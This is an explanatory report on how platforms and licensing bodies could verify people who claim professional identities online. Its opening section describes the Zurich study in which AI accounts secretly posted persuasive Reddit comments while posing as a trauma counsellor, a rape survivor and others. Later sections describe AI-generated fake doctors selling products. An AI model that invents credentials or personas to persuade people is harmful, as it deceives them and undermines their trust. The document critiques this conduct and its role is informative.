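On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their mind even partly, they award its writer a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, an anonymous team at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to post arguments there. The forum's moderators told members about this on 26 April 2025 in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025).

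The team described its method in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). The researchers randomly assigned each new post to one of three conditions, which differed in the information or training the language models received. The models wrote 16 candidate replies, another model chose the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner, typically after about 15 minutes. A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful content.

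| Condition | What the AI had to go on | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post's title and text | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Personalised | Also a model's guesses at the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Community aligned | Training on earlier comments that had earned deltas | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

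The team concluded that AI was three to six times as persuasive as the forum's users, but that comparison is less certain than the intervals suggest. The researchers analyzed only 478 of the 1,061 posts the accounts had commented on, because they dropped every post that was later deleted. People who remain unpersuaded may be more likely to abandon and delete their posts, in which case dropping them raises the success rate. The researchers do not say whether they also dropped deleted posts from the human baseline.

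The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas for the whole experiment, a rate of about 8%. That is well above the human rate but half the rate of the two best conditions.

Deltas also tend to overstate persuasion. The people who award them have asked for counterarguments, and they may be conceding one small point. The researchers did not check later whether the change lasted.

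### The identities, and why their effect is unknown

The accounts claimed identities that suited their arguments. One posed as a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, another as a rape survivor and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Others posed as doctors, lawyers and veterans, according to The Decoder. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that wrote "I work at a domestic violence shelter, and I've seen firsthand" while arguing against a "men vs women" narrative.

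Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments, which Reddit had allowed the moderators to release. They labelled the comments with a language model and found no systematic errors in the 100 identity labels they checked. The accounts adopted an identity in 42.9% of comments and appealed to personal experience in 64.7%. They cited formal credentials in only 59 comments (3.9%).

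So even if a credential doubled a comment's chance of a delta from 8% to 16%, those 59 comments would have received only about five extra deltas. But the 3.9% does not include every claim to an occupation. For example, a claim to have seen something while working at a shelter would probably count as experience instead.

The experiment cannot show how much a claimed occupation helped, because the researchers never varied it on its own. They randomised what information the models received about the poster, and the models could invent identities as they wrote. A comment by the "counsellor" therefore differed from other comments in argument, tone and often topic, as well as in claimed identity. The tournament then selected the draft that the judging model ranked highest, so any false identity that reached the forum was part of an argument already chosen over 15 others.

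The released comments cannot settle the question either, because they are not labelled by condition or model. A cleaner test would have been to post the same argument with and without the words "as a trauma counsellor", as researchers have done with profiles in controlled experiments on titles.

*We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, a commentary in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, adds that the researchers did not control for bots and trolls among the people they tried to persuade. They did check that quick replies could not explain the AI's lead.

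Guessing at the poster's age and politics raised the rate by about one percentage point, which could easily be chance. Similarly, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found across three experiments with 76,977 participants that training a model to persuade, and prompting it well, mattered more than personalisation. The Zurich accounts may have done well mostly because they produced relevant, well-organised arguments within minutes.

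### The objections and the university's response

The researchers knowingly broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI. They told the moderators that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. The moderators replied that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on people without their consent. They also objected that the researchers had switched from the "values based arguments" in their approved plan to personalised ones without going back to the ethics commission.

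In one prompt, the researchers falsely told the model that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, who called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, worried that members would no longer trust that they were arguing with people.

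The university first said that suppressing publication would be disproportionate because the risks were minimal and the insights important. It gave the lead researcher a formal warning. After Reddit threatened legal action, the university told 404 Media that the researchers had decided not to publish (404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). It also disclosed that its ethics committee had given them non-binding advice beforehand to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The university promised stricter reviews.

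The subject is important, which is a reasonable argument for a field experiment, because researchers cannot tell from a downloaded archive whether a false counsellor would go unnoticed in a live discussion. The researchers report that no user suggested AI might have written the comments. But their design could not isolate the effect of the false identities, so it is hard to see what the invented rape survivor added that would justify the deception.

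### A failed check and no check

Newspaper readers had some reason to trust Santini beyond her title, because they could assume that a reporter had checked who she was. When the reporter had not, the newspaper's reputation made her unchecked claim more credible. Her quotes were often a sentence or two of opinion, so readers had little else to judge.

Nobody on r/changemyview vouched for the trauma counsellor. Readers saw a pseudonym and an argument of around 200 words. They could judge the reasoning without trusting the writer, but they had to trust the writer to accept what the counsellor claimed to have seen at work. Like the supposed nurse's account of al-Shifa, those claims were evidence only if the speaker had been there.

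A newspaper can fix its checks fairly easily by phoning the expert and looking up the licence. Requiring everyone on the forum to prove such claims would silence some of the people whose experience the AI accounts were imitating, because a real counsellor may post under a pseudonym to protect clients, and a real survivor may not want family to know.

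## Verification by platforms: badges and how readers misread them

A badge lets a platform vouch for an account, so readers don't each have to check it. This helps only if readers know what the platform checked and draw the right conclusion. In *Virtual lab coats*, Geels, Graßl and colleagues (2024) tested whether readers do this, with two experiments comparing authors who had no badge, a verified identity or a verified credential.

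### Two experiments on badges

In August 2021 the researchers showed each of 525 people in the United Kingdom one invented tweet from an unfamiliar author. Some read that drinking four or more cups of coffee a day is linked to a higher risk of a heart muscle disease. Others read that cattle disease would add 12% to household grocery bills. The author had either no badge, a badge confirming their identity, or a badge confirming that they worked for University College Hospital.

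Participants rated how credible the author and the message were, and how likely they were to share the message. The researchers then explained what the badges meant, showed the same tweet again and repeated the questions.

They ran a second version in December 2022 with 590 people and analysed the answers of 491. This time the posts did not look like tweets. The medical claim, about screening older patients to prevent strokes, was accurate, and a post about hackers attacking connected cars replaced the one about groceries. Instead of a badge, some participants saw a signature, a line below the post stating the author's verified expertise.

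The table gives each badge's effect on the credibility of the message, compared with the same post without a badge. An effect of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds of a higher rating. "Unclear" means the data fit a real effect and no effect about equally well.

| Post | Identity badge, first look | Identity badge, after explanation | Medical badge, first look | Medical badge, after explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
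| Coffee and heart disease (2021) | 0.73 | 1.65 | 1.00 | 3.01 |
| Grocery bills (2021) | Unclear | 0.86 | 0.68 | About 2.1 |
| Screening and strokes (2022) | Unclear | 1.13 | Unclear | 2.01 |
| Attacks on connected cars (2022) | Unclear | 1.21 | Unclear | 1.62 |

The 2.1 is the midpoint of the range Geels and colleagues give, 1.54 to 2.66. They also print 2.66 as the estimate, which must be a slip.

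Before the researchers explained the badges to participants, the badges had an effect in the 2021 experiment but hardly any in the 2022 one, where the only clear result was that a medical badge or signature made the author of the medical post more credible. Many people may not have noticed the badge. In 2021 only 38.5% correctly identified the one they had seen, and some of those were probably guessing. After the explanation, the effects were large in both experiments. Effects on sharing were smaller and often unclear.

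### Two errors

One error is to assume a message is true because the account is genuine. A passport check can confirm Ann Smith's identity, but she may know nothing about hearts. The identity badge still made the inaccurate coffee claim more credible, even before the explanation.

Another misreading of badges is the virtual lab coat effect, in which a credential makes unrelated posts seem more credible. When an author had a hospital job, a forecast about grocery bills had roughly double the odds of a higher rating. The badge confirmed only that the author worked for the hospital, so the author could have been an accountant there.

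"Error" is a little harsh for both, because some extra trust is reasonable. People who post under a verified name have a reputation to lose, and hospital staff may be better than average at reading research. But when participants were given an explanation of exactly what each badge confirmed, the effect of an irrelevant badge grew, though it should have weakened.

Geels and colleagues found that much of the growth came from people who had just learned about verification giving lower ratings to posts without a badge. This suspicion would be useful against fake doctors, but it would also fall on honest doctors who have no badge. After reading a page about badges, participants may also have guessed that the researchers expected badges to matter.

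The signature did somewhat better than the badge. After the explanation, a medical signature raised the credibility of the medical post about as much as the badge did (2.00). On the post about cars, its effect was 0.52, too small to be sure of, compared with 1.62 for the badge. Readers see a signature after the message, when they can ask whether the expertise fits the topic. The signature was also new to them, so they may have read it more carefully than they would once they were used to it.

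### How far the results reach

Geels and colleagues conclude that verified information about sources, in the forms they tested, seems more likely to boost misinformation than to hinder it. They advise against using credential badges in that form on social media, but they think the idea is promising and suggest trying it in a less hurried setting, such as Wikipedia.

The conclusion about misinformation goes further than the data, because the researchers never compared a true and a false version of the same post. If verified doctors are right about medicine more often than strangers are, a badge that makes people believe them will make people's beliefs more accurate on average, even if it sometimes makes false claims more convincing. Whether this holds depends on which doctors apply for the badge and on what the platform does when they mislead.

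The experiments also differ from ordinary use. None of the participants had seen a credential badge before, and each judged one invented post on a dry subject. On a contested subject, the author's politics would probably matter more, as Güngör and colleagues found with abortion.

The data are also old. Twitter began selling its blue badge between the two experiments, and Geels and colleagues suggest that the resulting turmoil may partly explain the weaker first impressions in 2022. People who think anyone can buy a blue tick may now give it even less weight. Two experiments from 2019, before the sales began, one by Vaidya and colleagues and the other by Edgerly and Vraga, found no sign that Twitter's badge made posts more credible. Geels and colleagues point out, however, that the methods used could not distinguish between having no effect and having an effect that went undetected.

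### How YouTube admits health professionals

YouTube is the clearest example of a large platform verifying credentials. It introduced labels for health sources in 2021, at first for institutions. In October 2022 it invited individual licensed professionals in the United States to apply, and in 2023 it did the same in Britain.

Doctors, nurses, psychologists, marriage and family therapists, and clinical social workers can now apply in ten countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Canada, Mexico, Brazil, Japan, South Korea and Indonesia. Google's *New ways for registered healthcare professionals in India to reach people* announced the scheme there as well, but YouTube's current help page mentions India only for bodies such as accredited hospitals, which do not need to apply. According to YouTube, an individual's application works like this:

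1. The channel has to qualify. It must mainly cover health, have no active strikes for breaking YouTube's rules, and have more than 1,500 hours of public viewing in the past year or 1.5 million views of short videos in the past 90 days.
2. The applicant promises to follow a set of principles for sharing health information, which medical bodies helped to write.
3. LegitScript, an outside company, arranges a check of the licence, sometimes with the licensing body.
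4. YouTube reviews the channel and usually decides within one or two months.
5. An accepted channel may start to appear in the health features in two to three months, and YouTube reassesses it from time to time.

Applicants in Britain must also have no disinformation in their past videos, according to the BBC's *YouTube starts verifying health workers in the UK*. Pharmaceutical companies, health insurers and medical device makers cannot apply.

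YouTube gives no worldwide total in its help pages. In Germany, it had admitted more than 100 institutions and individual creators by the time *Health Shelf*, an article on the pharmacy assistants' site PTA in Love, described the scheme's introduction there. They included university hospitals, health magazines and individual doctors. That is far fewer than the number of doctors in Germany, but most doctors do not make videos, and few of those who do would reach 1,500 hours of viewing.

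### What a viewer learns from the panel

Viewers see the result in two places. A panel under the video reads, for example, "From a licensed doctor in the UK", and a search for a medical condition may show a "health shelf" of videos from approved sources at the top of the results. The panel is more like the signature that Geels and colleagues tested than a tick, because it states the credential in words and sits below the content. YouTube describes it as a feature of videos on health topics, so it should not appear under a doctor's video about cars.

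The lab coat effect could still occur within medicine, because "licensed doctor" covers a dermatologist talking about vaccines as well as an immunologist. The panel in the BBC's example did not give a specialty. YouTube could add the specialty where the licensing body records it.

The scheme does not stop an invented doctor from posting. In South Korea, one of the ten countries, a public health agency examined the 100 most-viewed videos on older people's health posted there in April 2026 (Kim, 2026, *할머니, 건강 유튜브 봐요?*). AI had helped to make 42 of them, and 24 of those posed as the work of doctors or other experts. Real experts appeared in only six.

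For the scheme to protect viewers, they would have to notice that the panel was missing and know what that meant. A missing panel often doesn't mean the speaker is a fake, because the speaker may be a real doctor with a small channel, or a pharmacist, whose profession is not on YouTube's list. After a member of parliament raised the findings, Google's Korean office reviewed 51 channels and closed ten of them.

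On 25 November 2026, a judge in São Paulo, Brazil, ordered Google to pay 2 million reais (about $350,000) in a case over fake doctors on YouTube, according to iGuRu.gr's *Ψεύτικοι γιατροί στο YouTube* (2026). One of the fake doctors promised a cure for diabetes. Google is also closing 14 channels.

### Blue ticks for people who do not exist

Most other platforms check identity, if they check anything. Their badges originally showed that a celebrity's or company's account was genuine. Twitter changed this in November 2022 by letting any user buy a badge for $8. Geels and colleagues recount that some buyers promptly impersonated companies, whose share prices fell. In late 2025 the European Commission fined X (formerly Twitter) €120 million for breaking the EU's Digital Services Act, partly because anyone could buy verified status without X meaningfully checking who they were.

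TikTok's badge is free and goes to notable accounts that TikTok has confirmed as genuine. Since 2023, LinkedIn has let members confirm their identity with an official document and their employer with a work email. The employer check comes closest to credential verification, since it can confirm that somebody works at a hospital. But it is optional, so an invented expert can skip it without looking odd.

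Meta Verified is a paid subscription for Facebook and Instagram. Subscribers ordinarily have to send photo ID, use their legal name on the profile and show their face in the profile picture. No AI-generated healer could meet those conditions, yet Maldita.es' *Meta is giving its “verified” blue check to AI-generated “doctors” and “healers”* (2026) identified 25 Instagram accounts with a verified badge that present AI-made people as sources of health advice. Together, the accounts had more than five million followers, and their videos had over 389 million views.

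One of these accounts presents "Baba Matryona" as a village healer in Siberia who offers a natural way to reverse high blood pressure. Her profile links to an Amazon page for a hydration powder that, according to its description, is not intended to treat any disease. The operator earns an affiliate commission through the links on these accounts. The person behind one account told Maldita.es that they would not sell it for less than $30,000.

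How the accounts got their badges is unclear. Meta's rules allow it to verify some users by their activity across its products, such as how long they have used a name and how complete their profiles are. Most of the 25 accounts had matching profiles on Facebook and Threads, so they could plausibly have qualified that way. An operator could also have passed verification with a real face and changed the face later, but Meta says it reviews such changes.

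Maldita.es found the 25 verified accounts by looking for verified accounts, so they do not show how common the problem is. Maldita.es' *AI-generated Doctors are Selling you Unauthorised Products on Instagram* (2026) gives a better idea, since it covers 25 accounts chosen because they called themselves doctors. Three had the blue badge, with over 800,000 followers between them. The whole group had over 397 million views, and the rest did well without the badge, so it does not seem necessary for success. It may still help, because Meta also promises subscribers better placement in search.

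Meta could easily have seen other warning signs without checking a licence register. Of those 25 "doctors", 96% had accounts less than a year old and 44% had already changed their name. The "Dr. Marlon Campbell" account first showed a lemon in a white coat, then a doctor with Asian features, and now shows a Black American. Meta later told Maldita.es that it had acted against some of the accounts.

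Amazon is in an even better position because it pays the commissions, so it presumably knows where the money goes, whoever appears in the video. Its rules already deny commission on false or deceptive social media content, and stopping the payments would remove much of the reason to invent a healer. Maldita.es notes that both companies earn money from the arrangement, Meta from subscriptions and Amazon from sales.

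### Labels, file records and advertiser checks

Platforms have other tools that could catch a false professional without verifying anyone's identity. YouTube and TikTok require creators to label realistic AI-made video, but this rule depends largely on the creator's honesty. Maldita.es (2026) describes a "Dr" Camille Reyes, who first appeared on YouTube in June 2026. Her YouTube videos carry an AI label, but her Facebook videos do not. In South Korea, Google added labels to 13 videos that should already have had them.

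Some operators of the verified Instagram accounts put the hashtag #syntheticperformer in their descriptions. The hashtag in effect admits that the person shown is synthetic, and software could detect it, yet most of their videos still had no visible label. Maldita.es argues that platforms should add one under the Digital Services Act, because the act lists prominent markings among the measures very large platforms can take against realistic fakes. But the passage it cites is about video that resembles existing people, so it clearly applies to a clone of a real doctor and less clearly to an invented doctor who resembles nobody in particular.

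Under the Content Credentials standard, a camera or editing program can also attach a signed record of how it made or changed a file, and a platform can display that record to viewers. A screen recording of the file does not keep the record, so a missing record proves nothing. The standard may be more useful to real doctors, who could sign their genuine videos and tell patients to distrust any others that appear to show them.

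Advertiser checks confirm who is paying for an advertisement. Kilo is a real company, so it would presumably have passed one, but the check would not have examined the doctors in its advertisements. The check still gives the police, or a doctor impersonated with AI, a name to pursue if the advertiser's documents are genuine.

| Check | Invented professional | Cloned professional | Real doctor who misleads |
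|---|---|---|---|
| Identity badge with photo ID | Cannot get the badge, if the platform insists on ID | Catches an account in the doctor's name, but not a clip on somebody else's account | Passes |
| YouTube's licence check | Cannot get the panel, but can still post | Cannot get the panel, but can still post | Passes, unless the review of the channel finds a problem |
| AI label | Reveals the AI, if the maker admits it or software detects it | Reveals the AI on the same conditions | Misses ordinary footage |
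| Record of a file's origin | Reveals the AI, if the record survives | Helps the real doctor prove which videos are genuine | No help |
| Advertiser check | Identifies the payer, not the "doctor" | Identifies someone the real doctor can pursue | Identifies who paid |

### Real doctors who mislead

The last column is the weakest. Most of the doctors whom Sule and colleagues found spreading false claims about COVID-19 still had a licence.

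Popular videos by doctors are often poorly supported even when nobody means to deceive. HealthDay (2026) summarises a study of 309 popular YouTube videos about cancer and diabetes. Fewer than one in five had high-quality evidence, and about two-thirds had low-quality, very low-quality or no evidence. Videos with weaker evidence often got more views. Weak evidence does not make a claim false, but a panel under the video would not help a viewer tell well-supported claims from poorly supported ones.

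Pseudonyms complicate verification further. Indicator reported on Vitality Sphere, a network of accounts that posted AI-made health videos, including one about cancer. Its verified Facebook page credited a surgeon called Dr. Kim Bado, a name that Indicator said was a pseudonym for a real doctor. A platform that privately checked the doctor's licence would have found one, but anyone who searched a register for Bado would have concluded that the doctor was invented.

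YouTube's scheme goes beyond the licence in two ways. Vishaal Virani, who leads YouTube's health work in Britain, said in BMJ Future Health's *What is the place of the clinical content creator* (2024) that videos a brand has paid for cannot appear on the health shelves. This rule addresses a doctor's motives, which no licence covers. YouTube also reviews what the channel has published, although PTA in Love reports that it judges the channel as a whole rather than each video.

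There is some evidence that videos have improved. In *Quality and reliability of cancer- and tumor-related videos on YouTube*, a review of earlier studies, no study that collected videos in 2018–2019 rated its sample as high quality, while 31.3% of those that collected them in 2023–2025 did. The rise coincides with YouTube's health measures but may have other causes, because the studies assessed different videos, often years after upload.

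A German case shows more directly how the scheme can change what a channel publishes. Roland Liebscher-Bracht and his wife Petra Bracht, a doctor, run the most popular German-language health channel on YouTube. They said that to join the scheme they deleted 118 videos that did not meet its requirements and revised more than 300 others. Petra Bracht already had her licence, and YouTube could offer her a larger audience.

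## Verification by licensing bodies: registers and digital credentials

YouTube can check licences one application at a time because few doctors have big channels. Checking everyone who claims to be a doctor, nurse or veteran would depend much more on the official bodies that keep records of who is licensed or who served.

### What the registers hold

Each American state licenses its own doctors and nurses and has its own page for looking up licences. Two national bodies combine most of these records. The Federation of State Medical Boards runs DocInfo, which shows where a doctor holds a licence and whether a board has disciplined them. The nursing boards' national council runs Nursys, which does much the same for nurses.

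The US federal agency that runs Medicare gives health care providers a ten-digit number, the National Provider Identifier, for billing. In Britain, the General Medical Council registers doctors for the whole country, and the Nursing and Midwifery Council registers nurses.

| Source | Who may search it | What software can do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocInfo | Anyone, free | The Federation sells data to hospitals and similar bodies; the public page is for single searches | Most other health professions |
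| Nursys | Anyone, free | Employers can enrol their nurses and get automatic alerts | Nursing assistants and other unlicensed carers |
| National Provider Identifier registry | Anyone, free | Anyone can query it by program or download all of it | Proof that the provider has a licence |
| General Medical Council register | Anyone, free | Organisations can pay for a copy and regular updates | Doctors licensed only abroad |
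| Nursing and Midwifery Council register | Anyone, free | Employers can check many nurses at once | Nurses licensed only abroad |

The National Provider Identifier registry is the easiest source for software to query but the least informative. Providers enter their own details, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs the registry, warns that having a number does not show that someone is licensed. Students and nutritionists can get one too. The last digit is calculated from the other nine by a fixed formula, so a program can reject about nine in ten invented numbers without looking them up.

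A platform could compare 100,000 self-described American doctors with the whole identifier file in minutes, and with the medical boards' records if the Federation agreed to sell it access for that purpose. The harder problem is that none of these five sources shows a photograph or lists the professional's social media accounts, so a match confirms only that such a doctor exists.

### Military service records

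No American register lists all veterans. The National Personnel Records Center in St. Louis, part of the National Archives, keeps the files of people who have left the armed forces. Veterans can request their whole file. Anyone else can send in a form to get basic facts about a named person, such as dates of service, rank, assignments and decorations, and sometimes a photograph.

A US military service record is better evidence than an entry in a medical register, because it can show where someone served. A reporter can use one to check a single doubtful claim of service, but a platform can't check a million users this way, because staff search for each file individually and often need a date of birth or service number to distinguish people with the same name. A fire in 1973 also destroyed at least 16 million files, mostly of men who left the Army before 1960.

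The Defense Department does have a fast service for checking active-duty status, built for lenders because they may not take certain legal actions against people on active duty. It accepts large batches of names and reports whether each person was on active duty on a given date. The user has to supply a date of birth or Social Security number, and the results don't include where the person served or what medals they earned. OnlyFans could have used it to find that no Sergeant Jessica Foster was serving, if the account had provided those details.

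Companies such as ID.me and SheerID already confirm military status for retailers that offer discounts, so veterans are used to proving their service online. Retailers only need to know whether a customer served, but someone judging a story about a battle needs to know whether the speaker's unit was there, and even a full service record would not show what the speaker saw.

### Anyone can copy a number

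Registers are public so that patients can look up their doctors, but impostors can use them too. Someone who invents a doctor named James Miller can find a real cardiologist of that name in Ohio and copy his provider number and office address from the federal registry. If a platform asks for a licence number, the impostor can copy it from the state's search page.

The check then does harm, because the platform gives the impostor a badge that Dr. Miller earned. The platform may also refuse the real Dr. Miller when he applies, because his number is already in use.

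A platform can make copied credentials harder to use by also asking for photo ID and checking that the names match. The impostor then has to find a doctor who shares their real name, or forge a passport. This is a sensible improvement, and it costs little for a platform that already checks ID for paid badges. But users have to give passport scans to social media companies, and AI has made convincing forgeries easier to produce.

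The platform could instead send a one-time code through the licensing board, which generally has an email address for each licensee. The board would forward the code to the doctor, and the applicant would type it in. An impostor who had only copied the doctor's license number would not receive it. Contact details go out of date and scammers break into email accounts, but the method needs no new technology, and a small board could probably run it.

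### A credential that proves who holds it

A more secure method uses digital signatures. A person has two linked keys, which are long numbers. The private key stays secret, usually in a protected chip in a phone, and produces signatures. Anyone can use the public key to check that the private key made a signature, but cannot work out the private key from it. For a doctor, it would work like this:

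1. The doctor's phone creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one.
2. The licensing body checks the doctor's identity, in person or against its records.
3. It issues a small file with the doctor's name, profession, licence status and public key, and signs the file with its own private key. The doctor stores this credential on the phone.
4. When the doctor asks a platform for a badge, the platform sends the phone a random number that it has never used before.
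5. The phone signs that number, together with the platform's name, and returns it with the credential.
6. The platform checks the licensing body's signature on the credential, then uses the public key inside to check the signature on the random number.

The fifth step is the proof of possession. An impostor can copy the credential and even the doctor's reply to an earlier request, but the platform sends a different random number each time, and only the doctor's phone can sign it. The signed reply also includes the platform's name, so a fake site can't collect a signature and use it on a real one.

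W3C, which sets the main standards for the web, publishes a common format for digital credentials called the Verifiable Credentials Data Model. Version 2.0 became a full standard in May 2025. In this case, the licensing body issues the credential, the doctor holds it and the platform checks it. The licensing body does not need to know when or where the doctor uses it. Hospitals in England tried a similar approach during the pandemic with a digital staff passport, which let health workers carry signed proof of their identity and employment checks from one hospital to another.

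The scheme would not have removed the deepfakes of David Taylor-Robinson, but the account that posted them would have had no badge. The same signatures could also speed up checks on advertisements featuring doctors, because a platform could send the video's digital fingerprint to the doctor's phone and ask for a signature. Divya Perumal would have refused to sign, and there would have been no phone to receive the request for the Kilo network's "Dr. Elizabeth Hartman".

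The proof covers the account only at the time of the check. A doctor could sell the account a week later, or rent it to a supplement company. Platforms would need to repeat the check periodically, and whenever an account changes its name, as many of the AI-made Instagram doctors had done.

### The EU wallet in December 2026

The European Union has the largest plan for putting such credentials on phones. A 2024 regulation requires every member state to offer its residents a digital identity wallet, an app that holds official documents and shows them on request. The regulation lists professional qualifications, titles and licences among the facts that approved issuers must be able to check electronically against official records. The wallet and the W3C standard use the same three roles, though their technical formats differ in places.

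EU countries have until 24 December 2026 to offer a digital identity wallet, but nearly all of them will miss the deadline, according to Gatis Ozols, a senior Latvian official quoted in Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). At the start of December, the European Commission was still writing the rules for certifying wallets, and Latvia was still arranging to buy its own.

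The delay in launching European Digital Identity (EUDI) wallets is not surprising. Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* quotes the EU's cybersecurity agency as finding that no country had deployed or certified a wallet in early 2026. By mid-September, three countries had delivered one, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). Liang (2026) reported in *Europe’s digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout* that Romania launched its ROWallet at about that time. *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption*, an online tracker of 37 jurisdictions, still listed three wallets in full use on 26 October, with eight more in public trials and 22 in closed trials.

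Ozols and the trackers may be counting different things, since a country can release an app before anyone has certified it. Either way, no platform could have relied on the wallet to check doctors across Europe in 2026.

Large online platforms will have to accept the wallet, starting around November 2027 according to the consultancy GDPR Local's *EU Digital Identity Wallet*. But the duty applies only where a platform requires users to identify themselves and the user chooses the wallet. It does not oblige TikTok to ask anyone for a medical licence or to display one. A platform that wanted a badge for doctors would still have to build it, and a medical regulator in each country would have to issue the licence in digital form.

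Using the wallet is also voluntary. *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, a guide by Estonia's information systems authority (RIA), explains that people can keep using their ID cards and that the wallet is generally free. Making a wallet free and available may not be enough to get people to use it. Romania has had a state digital identity since 2023, yet it ranks last in the EU for use of electronic identity, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform.

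### A worked example

Low enrolment matters because viewers also have to interpret accounts without a badge. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has counted how many of the people claiming a medical title online do so falsely.

Suppose a platform has 100,000 accounts that claim to belong to doctors, and 20,000 of them are false. It first checks licence numbers. Of the genuine doctors, 95% pass, and the rest mistype something or have changed their name. Half of the false accounts also pass because they use a real doctor's number. The platform then switches to proof of possession, and only 1% of the false accounts pass, perhaps because their owners bribed a doctor or deceived the licensing body when they enrolled.

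| | Number check, 95% of genuine doctors pass | Proof of possession, 95% enrol | Proof of possession, 30% enrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine accounts with a badge | 76,000 | 76,000 | 24,000 |
| False accounts with a badge | 10,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Share of badges that are right | 88% | 99.7% | 99% |
| Genuine accounts without a badge | 4,000 | 4,000 | 56,000 |
| False accounts without a badge | 10,000 | 19,800 | 19,800 |
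| Share of accounts without a badge that are genuine | 29% | 17% | 74% |

About 88% of the accounts that pass the number check are genuine, but 10,000 impostors also receive an official-looking badge. The impostors may be the most active accounts because they are trying to make money. If each one got five times as many views as a genuine doctor, about 40% of all views of badged accounts would go to impostors.

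Proof of possession nearly eliminates that problem, even when few doctors enrol, so a viewer who sees the badge can rely on it. But the badge gives viewers little help in judging accounts without one. Before the platform introduced badges, 80% of accounts were genuine. With 30% enrolment, 74% of the accounts without a badge are genuine, so a viewer who treated a missing badge as a warning would be wrong about three times in four. Viewers who ignored missing badges would be no better protected from the 19,800 impostors than before.

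In this example, an account without a badge is more likely false than genuine only once about 75% of the real doctors have enrolled. The threshold depends on how common impostors are. If half the accounts were false, an account without a badge would be more likely false than genuine even with very low enrolment, but mostly because any claim to be a doctor would then be doubtful.

A platform could get around low enrolment by requiring the credential only in high-stakes cases, such as before an account that claims a medical title can run advertisements, earn commission on supplements or pass 50,000 followers. The rule would not affect most doctors, but an impostor would have to drop the title or go without the advertising, the commission and the larger following.

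### China's rules

China has gone much further and made enrolment compulsory. Western accounts of its rules often get the date and scope wrong. In late October 2025, posts spread on TikTok, X and Facebook claiming that a new law required influencers to hold a degree before discussing medicine, law, finance or education, and several newspapers repeated the claim.

*No new Chinese law on influencers; livestream regulations took effect in 2022* (2025), a fact-check by Hong Kong's Annie Lab, found no such law in the records of China's legislature or its internet regulator. Posts claiming otherwise seem to have been describing Article 13 of the Code of Conduct for Online Presenters, which the broadcasting regulator and the culture ministry issued in June 2022. The South China Morning Post's *China bans over 30 live-streaming behaviours* covered the code at the time.

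Article 13 applies to livestreams that need a high level of expertise, and gives medicine and health, finance, law and education as examples. The presenter must hold the relevant professional qualification and register it with the platform, which must review and record it. The Code also covers people who appear in uploaded videos and presenters made with AI, but Article 13 refers only to livestreams and does not mention degrees. The penalties the broadcasting regulator has described are bans and blacklisting. The widely reported fine of 100,000 yuan comes from a different law.

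Other rules cover what Article 13 leaves out. Since 1 August 2022, any occupation shown on an account has had to match the user's real one, and platforms have had to verify users by phone or ID number (China Justice Observer, *Administrative Provisions on Internet User Account Information*). For example, someone who wants to register as "doctor Zhang" must be a doctor with credentials that the platform can verify, according to China Daily. Rules from July 2023 made platforms primarily responsible for reviewing qualifications (Caixin Global, *China strengthens rules for self-media with onus on platforms to vet content*, 2023). The press also wrote about an "influencer law" that took effect on 1 September 2026, but it covers the agencies that manage influencers (Šarić, *Novi kineski zakon o influencerima stupa na snagu*, 2026).

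Four Chinese government bodies issued the strictest rules on medicine in a notice on 1 August 2025. Accounts without a qualification may not publish professional medical content, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2025). The notice also requires platforms to remove fake doctors, formulaic medical posts written by AI, and sellers who urge people to refuse treatment in order to sell them supplements. China Daily's *China steps up supervision over online health science popularization* (2025) adds that platforms must check a medical licence or proof of employment, and that creators must work for a medical institution, a medical school or a drug research institute. Existing accounts had two months from the platform's request to comply, while new accounts must wait for the platform's approval.

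This changes the arithmetic in the worked example. If every genuine doctor has to enrol before posting, an account that gives medical advice without a credential belongs to either an impostor or a doctor breaking the rule, and the platform can remove it without deciding which. Copying is also harder than in the American case, because the platform already has the user's ID number or phone number and some platforms ask for something that no register publishes. For example, the video platform Bilibili lists written consent from the person's institution among the documents it accepts.

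Nobody seems to have published figures on whether the rules have reduced the number of false doctors. Enforcement has taken time. Zhengzhou Daily (2022) searched a large platform for finance accounts about a month after the Code appeared. Most of the top results were verified, but some unverified accounts were streaming investment advice. In October 2025, Beijing's internet regulator was still telling platforms to block accounts that impersonated doctors and lawyers.

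The rules also exclude many people who have something useful to contribute. WeChat, one of the largest platforms, requires accounts registered as "doctor" or "nurse" to show that they work at a hospital in China's highest official tier, according to Annie Lab. An experienced village doctor would not qualify, nor would a nurse who had retired from a top-tier hospital. The notice leaves platforms to decide when patients' descriptions of their own illness count as professional medical content.

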